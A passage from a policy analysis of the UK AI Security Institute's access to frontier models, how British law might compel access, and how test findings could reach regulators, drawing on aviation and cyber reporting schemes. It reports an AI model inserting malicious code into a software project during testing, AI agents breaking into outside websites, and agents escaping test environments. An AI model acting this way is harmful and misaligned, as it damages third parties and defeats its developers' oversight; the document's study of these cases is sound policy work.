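The evidence for the request is better than for most anonymously sourced stories. Politico cited a senior American official and a person familiar with the matter, as CNA notes, and a British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The reversal is less certain. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters when The Straits Times published *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

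British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. In his 12 October speech, published by The Tribune, Narayan said he had been working with Washington and the companies "to retain access", whereas the newspapers wrote about restoring it. Both accounts could be true if the White House made its request before any other new model was ready for AISI to test.

It's also unclear how long the restriction lasted. The 17 days that Cavanaugh and Camilleri give match the gap between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the figure may reflect the timing of the news coverage more than the length of the restriction. AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since early September, and there is no public record that it has tested the model since.

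Gemini 4 Argon is weak evidence that the request is over, because Politico named only OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, published on 1 December, are much better evidence. AISI tested the model with its safeguards off, so OpenAI was still giving it deep access to new models. The published accounts don't make clear whether AISI had Astra before release.

There is less evidence about Anthropic. On 23 October AISI and the company published a joint review of a July test in which Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0–13%. The two organisations were evidently still willing to share embarrassing results, but AISI had Mythos 5 before the September request.

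### Would AISI have done better somewhere else?

AISI had money, skilled staff and good relations with Anthropic when it was refused Mythos 5.1. A different parent body would probably not have helped, because no organisation outside the United States received the model. That excluded the EU's regulator and its cyber security agency, South Korea's public laboratory, any private evaluator in London and any unit of the Cabinet Office. The American official's stated reason, that the developers are "American companies", would apply wherever Britain placed AISI.

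Placement could still have affected how quickly access came back, because AISI had a minister to lobby for it. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* repeats the Telegraph's account that Narayan's lobbying led to the reversal. He and his colleagues raised the matter at the United Nations and at the King's gathering of AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland.

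However, the White House might have reversed its request without lobbying. In June it had begun to ease a much stricter measure within two weeks. The September request was meant to last only until American reviews were complete, and Anthropic had said from the start that it wanted to widen access. The lobbying probably helped, but the public evidence for this comes from one newspaper's report and a minister with an interest in taking credit.

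Being close to the Prime Minister may also have a drawback. Burnham wants global rules for AI and has made AISI part of his case for them. American officials who dislike the rules could see AISI as part of his campaign, and a tester less closely tied to Downing Street might more easily appear neutral. There is no evidence that this view of AISI was behind the September request.

No published agreement protects AISI from another request. The National Cyber Director whose office reportedly made this one lost his job in November, and his successors can change the policy again. Narayan told reporters that a country using someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

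### Could a British law have compelled access?

A British law could fine a company for refusing to hand over a model, but the company could avoid the fine by leaving the British market, which limits what the law can do. In the invented numbers used earlier for the decision rule, a company gained 3 by letting AISI test its model. Suppose its own government now asks it not to, and it would lose 5 in goodwill by ignoring the request. Sharing the model would then leave it 2 worse off, so a British penalty above 2 would be enough to make it share the model.

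Now suppose the home government issues a legal order against sharing the model, and breaking it would cost the company 50. Sharing would leave the company 47 worse off, so the British penalty for refusing would have to exceed 47. But if the company's entire British business is worth 30, it would leave Britain rather than pay the penalty or break the order, so no British penalty could get AISI the model.

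| Pressure from the home government (all numbers invented) | Result of sharing | Penalty needed | Value of British business | Can a British law work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3 | None | 30 | Not needed |
| Request, costing 5 to ignore | −2 | Above 2 | 30 | Yes |
| Legal order, costing 50 to break | −47 | Above 47 | 30 | No |

A British law might therefore have helped in September, when the White House reportedly made only a request, because Anthropic could have replied that it had a legal duty to let AISI test the model. The law would have been no use against the June export controls. A British court could fine Anthropic for obeying American law, but people who deliberately break American export controls can go to prison for up to 20 years. The difference between a request and an order is also smaller than it looks in the table, because a company that had just been through the June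 controls would know what might follow if it refused.

A law covering models on the British market also wouldn't have reached Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic wasn't offering it to anyone in Britain. Parliament could instead say that a company may sell AI services in Britain only if AISI can test all its new frontier models, including those it sells only elsewhere. That would give AISI grounds to test Mythos 5.1, but barring a company that refused would be risky, since British businesses and government departments would lose products they rely on and Britain accounts for only about 3% of the world economy.

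The EU's economy is about five times as large, so its threat should carry more weight. But the EU already had its legal powers when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, and it is not known to have used them to demand a model. Market access is the most obvious leverage for a country without leading developers, but nobody has yet tested it in a dispute with Washington.

A legal power would be much more useful against a company that wants to launch in Britain, because a threat to keep it from British customers has some force. In the June debate, a peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, and that Anthropic had released Fable 5 anyway. He wanted AISI to have a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister didn't dispute his account but defended the existing sector regulators.

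Parliament can also question companies that have staff in the country. On 13 October MPs asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind how they work with AISI, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Public questions can embarrass a company that refuses to cooperate, though the company can easily excuse its refusal if it is following its own government's wishes.

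### Useful findings

AISI's results are its best argument for access. Its latest cyber test, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

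AISI acknowledged that nobody was defending the test network, that some Windows protections were off, and that a mistake in the router's settings gave the models an easier start than intended. Even so, American officials who want to secure their own systems should find the results useful. They would struggle to get a similar public report from CAISSI, which has stopped publishing its research.

But useful findings protect AISI mainly when the company makes the decision. AISI's well-regarded April evaluation of the first Mythos model didn't prevent the September request. Mint's *AI oversight* argues that AISI's London base makes it more credible because it is outside Silicon Valley's financial and ideological bubble. A White House that wants to see new models first, though, has reason to be cautious about a tester outside the country.

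### Testing together with the Americans

Joint testing would address the reason the American official gave. If British testers worked alongside American ones during the US review, Washington wouldn't have to choose between securing its own systems and helping an ally. Otherwise, AISI may have to wait until the US government has finished. If AISI counted only as one of the June order's trusted partners, it could be testing a model that American banks were already using.

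The two countries' institutes tested models together in 2024, so the idea is practical. Finding the right partner is difficult now that security agencies such as the NSA have taken over much of CAISI's role. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which belongs to the intelligence agency GCHQ and helped to check the design of Zero Energy, may be better placed than AISI to work with the NSA. The Indian Express reports that AISI is already working with the US government to assess the latest models. The two governments haven't published the terms, so it's unclear whether AISI now takes part in the American review or still waits for it to end.

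### Intelligence ties

The record of who got which model offers little evidence that close intelligence ties make Washington more willing to trust British testers with a dangerous model. The limit on Mythos 5.1 covered Britain, Canada and Australia as well as countries with much weaker ties to American intelligence. The EU's cyber security agency was testing Mythos 5 by September, although the EU doesn't belong to those three countries' intelligence alliance with America. British spies may have argued AISI's case in private, but there is no public sign that they did or that it made a difference.

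### Chips, home-grown models and allies

In the longer term, the British government plans to respond by making something that other countries need. The minister told the Lords in June that sovereignty meant "building leverage over key parts of the value chain", not just controlling AI models. The government has a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, including up to £400 million to buy new types of chip.

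The Netherlands has such leverage, but its experience shows how hard it is to use. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so every leading AI developer depends on it. Yet the best-known use of that position came when the US government persuaded the Dutch government to restrict ASML's sales to China. Britain has nothing as hard to replace, and its hardware plan will take years to change that.

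Lord Tarassenko, the peer who wants to put AISI on a statutory footing, proposed in the same debate that the Alan Turing Institute lead a team to train a British model. He thought it would cost "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". A British model could keep some public services running if the United States cut off access to American models, but it wouldn't help AISI find out what Mythos can do.

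Several countries could also bargain together. If Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea and others all refused to buy a model that none of their testers had seen, the company would risk a much larger share of its sales. Burnham hopes to win support for common standards when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

So far, countries have mostly made their own arrangements. In June, OpenAI announced wider partnerships with organisations in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the EU, according to Axios. A government with such a partnership has less reason to risk it for a neighbour that doesn't have one.

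## How can findings reach a regulator without costing the tester its access?

A tester that finds a serious danger in a model has to decide whom to tell. If it reports everything to a body that can fine the developer, the developer may share less with the tester next time, as the earlier decision rule predicts. If it reports nothing, a few scientists may know about a danger that nobody with power is dealing with.

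An information gateway is a rule, set in advance, that states what a tester may or must pass to a regulator and how the regulator may use it. AISI has only promised, in its founding paper, to share findings with regulators where appropriate, so companies have to guess what it will pass on. Aviation and cyber security faced the same problem earlier, and both have working arrangements that AI safety bodies could borrow from.

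### Why American pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines, according to NASA's *ASRS*.

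The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary reporting scheme in spring 1975. After six months it had received no reports, according to *Safety through confidentiality*, an interview by the pilots' association AOPA with Linda Connell, who later ran the scheme's successor. Pilots didn't want to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Many people in aviation also distrusted the FAA because they believed it had manipulated or left out data from an earlier study of near-collisions that they had helped with (Eisenbraun, 1980, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*).

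The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not receive the reports itself and suggested NASA, which also does aviation research and has no power over pilots. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. It received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. That response can't be credited to the change of host alone, because the FAA had also gone to the main aviation organisations with an offer of immunity and anonymity.

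When a pilot sends in a report, NASA's analysts read it, remove anything that could identify the people involved and return the slip with the pilot's name on it as a receipt. They keep no copy of the slip. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA after removing the names.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. The FAA won't ask NASA for a report, and it can't use one, or anything derived from one, to punish anybody. It may still learn of a violation in some other way, for instance because a controller saw it. In that case it can record the violation, but the pilot avoids a fine or suspension by meeting four conditions:

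- the violation was accidental
- it didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unfit to fly
- the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days.

The confidentiality also doesn't cover the most serious cases. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with the names still attached, and the FAA learns of both.

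In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to end the immunity, under which a single report then protected everyone involved in an incident. Bond told Congress that in 1976 and 1977 the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, and that the immunity blocked another 116. One airline had handed its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. A congressman replied that more than a quarter of the lost cases had failed because the FAA didn't check with NASA in time. Bond settled for a compromise, and today the waiver covers only people who filed a report themselves.

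The narrower immunity doesn't seem to have discouraged pilots from reporting. ASRS received about 5,000 reports a year in the late 1970s. It now usually gets more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). More flights and online forms must account for some of that growth. But people seem willing to accept limited immunity if they trust the confidentiality, which the FAA says NASA has never breached.

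The anonymity of ASRS would be hard to copy for test results. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so a report without a name could have come from almost any of them. If AISI told a regulator that an unnamed leading model could break into a well-defended network, the regulator could identify the model in two or three guesses. It would also need the name, because it can't hold back a model without knowing which one it is.

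The system would suit near misses inside AI companies much better. An engineer who saw an agent get out of its test environment for ten minutes could report it to a neutral body without asking the company's lawyers. The FAA pays for ASRS and leaves NASA to run it, so a regulator can fund a go-between that it doesn't control. But the funding can be a weakness. Connell said in 2018 that the system's budget had been flat since 1997, while the number of reports kept breaking records.

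### The cyber centre's promise

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helps organisations that hackers have attacked. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, can fine the same organisations for failing to protect people's data. A company in the middle of an attack might not call the NCSC if it thought the call would lead to a fine.

In September 2023 the heads of the NCSC and the ICO signed a memorandum to deal with this. Its main term, quoted in Inside Privacy's *ICO encourages organizations to cooperate with NCSC*, is that the NCSC will not give the ICO information from an organisation it is helping unless that organisation consents. The memorandum is not legally binding, but it cites the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which restricts what the NCSC's parent, GCHQ, can disclose. Passing on the information without consent might therefore be unlawful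 anyway, which gives companies more protection than a minister's assurance would.

If the NCSC thinks a company may have a legal duty to tell the ICO about an attack, it reminds the company to consider its obligations. It doesn't give an opinion on whether the duty applies, and it doesn't notify the ICO itself. Immediately after an attack, the ICO tries to let companies deal with the NCSC first. It has also said it looks favourably on victims of nationally significant attacks who report to and work with the NCSC, and it promised to explore how to show that this reduces fines.

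Information moves more freely in the other direction. The ICO gives the NCSC anonymous, combined information about incidents and can share the details of any that are nationally significant. The ICO signed a similar memorandum with the National Crime Agency in September 2024 (ICO, 2024), and the agency made the same promise about consent, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO and NCA sign collaborative memorandum*.

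It is hard to tell how well the promise works, because nobody can count the companies that would have stayed silent without it. The ICO probably loses little information when the NCSC keeps quiet, because data protection law separately requires companies to report serious breaches of personal data, normally within 72 hours.

AISI couldn't copy this arrangement unless Parliament first required developers to tell a regulator when their models do badly in a test. No British law requires this now, so a consent rule alone would let the developer of a dangerous model keep the finding from everyone with the power to act.

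### What a gateway for AI would need

The rules should first define which findings the tester must report at once. AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested, so a duty to report every bypass would mean reporting every model. The list could be limited to findings that a model, with its launch safeguards in place, would seriously help someone trying to kill many people, or would act outside its developer's control in a way that could cause comparable harm. The tester would report those within 24 hours, whether or not the company agreed. A short list would also help the tester keep its access, because developers would know that it would keep ordinary flaws confidential.

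A tester can report even a grave finding without giving the regulator the model's weights, the test questions or the company's plans for its next product. To decide whether to hold back the model, the regulator needs to know its name, what the danger is, how deep the tester's access was and how sure the testers are.

Whether a finding can serve as evidence is a harder question. The FAA's ban covers anything derived from a report. A ban that wide would be a mistake for AI, because a regulator that heard about a danger from AISI might be unable to act on it. The law could instead let the regulator use a finding to order a fix or a delay, but not to impose a fine, unless the company had lied to the testers or released the model in defiance of an order. The regulator would have to run its own tests to fine the company for anything else. Some companies would escape fines they deserved, as some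 pilots did in the 1970s.

An AI tester could follow the software flaw centre at Carnegie Mellon, which publishes without waiting for a fix. If a company released a model unrepaired, the tester would publish a short warning on launch day, leaving out anything that helps an attacker. The company could ask for cuts to protect trade secrets, but the tester could say that it had made cuts and whether it thought they were justified. The tester shouldn't have to agree the warning with the regulator in advance, as the NCSC and the ICO do with press releases about incidents that involve them both, because the regulator could then delay it.

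The company also needs a way to dispute findings, since testers make mistakes. It could get the full result at the same time as the regulator and have five working days to reply. A second team could then repeat the disputed test, and security-cleared scientists from outside both organisations could judge the results. Meanwhile, the report would still go to the regulator, with the company's objection attached. Without such a procedure, a company that thinks the testers are wrong can only give in or stop cooperating.

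### One finding in four places

Suppose a company plans to launch a model worldwide on 1 March 2027. On 8 February, after testing a version with the safeguards off, government testers conclude that the model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. The company replies that its filters will block such questions and that the volunteers in the tests knew more biology than they admitted.

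| Placement | Who hears first | Who can delay the launch | Under what law | What the public learns before launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry (AISI) | Company, ministers, security partners | Only the company | None | Whatever ministers let out |
| Standards agency (CAISSI) | Company, Commerce Department, probably the White House | Commerce Department, indirectly | Export controls | Probably nothing from the testers |
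| Regulator (AI Office) | Company, the Office's own enforcement staff | European Commission, though it may have to wait for the launch | EU AI Act | Probably nothing until a formal decision |
| Stand-alone body | Company, then whoever its statute names | Depends on the statute | None exists yet | A warning, if it controls its own publications |

In Britain the Prime Minister could learn of the finding within a day and telephone the company's chief executive, but he would have little to threaten the company with. In October his AI minister, Narayan, told developers that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", according to Tech.eu, but that was advice. A bill before Parliament would let ministers direct regulators and the organisations they supervise to respond to cyber threats, but a biological virus isn't a cyber threat. If the company went ahead, ministers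 would have to choose between warning the public and protecting AISI's access to the company's next model.

The American testers can't block a launch, but their parent, the Commerce Department, could use export controls, as it did against Anthropic in June. The law behind those controls is meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, so it is poorly suited to a danger that Americans would face too, but it could still stop the launch. After that action, a company may see little difference between showing a model to NIST and showing it to an enforcer.

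The AI Office doesn't need a gateway, because its testers and enforcers are colleagues, but it would have little time. The company normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission restricts a model, which takes the process to 22 February and leaves a week for the decision. The Commission can move faster if the matter is urgent. But if the company successfully argued that the power doesn't cover unreleased models, the Commission could act only once people were using this one.

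No country has a stand-alone body, so there is no example to study. A body with only independence and the right to publish could still put some pressure on the company, because a public warning on launch day would worry its customers and insurers. Lord Tarassenko's proposal would leave any ban to ministers. Parliament could also let a minister or regulator postpone a launch by up to 30 days after a grave finding, which could move this one from 1 March to as late as 31 March and give a second team time to repeat the test. The tester wouldn't need that power itself, nor would it need to stand alone, since Parliament could apply the same rule to AISI's findings while AISI stays in the Cabinet Office. In either case the delay would apply only in Britain, so a determined novice elsewhere could use the model on 1 March.

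### Reporting duties in late 2026

Several laws now require reports about AI, but mostly about incidents, meaning things that have already gone wrong. The finding in the example would not count as an incident, because nobody has been hurt and the model hasn't escaped.

| Place | Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act | AI Office | Without undue delay | In force |
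| California | SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force |
| New York | RAISE Act | State office within the financial regulator | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| UK | Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Sector regulator and NCSC | 24 hours for a notice, 72 hours for a report | Before Parliament |

The EU's code of practice makes the Act's vague deadline more exact for signatories. They have two days to make a first report on serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyber security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The code also comes closest to covering test findings, because signatories are expected to send the AI Office a risk assessment by the time they release the model. But the company writes that assessment, so in the example it would probably play down the dispute.

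California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, plus some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. OpenAI could argue that the attack on Hugging Face fell outside it, since nobody was physically hurt. The state exempts the reports from public records requests and will publish only an anonymous annual summary, so companies have less reason to fear embarrassment. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, which brings it closer to ASRS than the other three are.

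Britain's bill began as a cyber security measure for essential services. When the government introduced it in November 2025, it required organisations such as energy and water companies to report significant cyber incidents to their regulator and the NCSC, as Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025) explains. It would also cover larger data centres, which the communications regulator, Ofcom, would supervise, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. So if an AI agent broke into a water company, the company would have to report it. The agent's developer might know much more about what had happened, but wouldn't have to report anything unless the rules also covered it.

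The government began to address this after the summer's accidents. On 12 October Narayan announced changes to the bill to cover serious AI incidents and near misses, and to make sure someone can review them properly. AISI, the NCSC and the culture department will together develop the procedures he promised for AI-agent incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A week later the government tabled an amendment meant to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen. Later regulations will set out the details, after a consultation with industry. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* adds that the government would share information abroad only with the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. That would leave out Japan, South Korea and Singapore, which all have AI safety institutes.

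Peers wanted to go further. Lord Tarassenko tabled three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, and Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience, which the government opposed, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Ministers also opposed a "kill switch" amendment that would have let the state intervene when a model malfunctioned, replying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". That is true of AI as a whole but doesn't explain why ministers couldn't order a company to suspend one model. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

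A duty to report does little if the company doesn't notice the incident. Neal Swaelens, who runs the security firm Manifold, told Infosecurity Magazine that reporting rules have to come with proper monitoring of what agents do. He pointed out that it took months for anyone to detect and disclose the OpenAI agent's break-in at the Australian government's health website.

It is also unclear how the reports would reach the people best able to understand them. In March 2026 an MP asked what systematic ways AISI had of learning about AI incidents in critical infrastructure, according to Parallel Parliament. Under the bill as introduced, reports would go to the regulators and the NCSC, but the new regulations could add AISI as a recipient.
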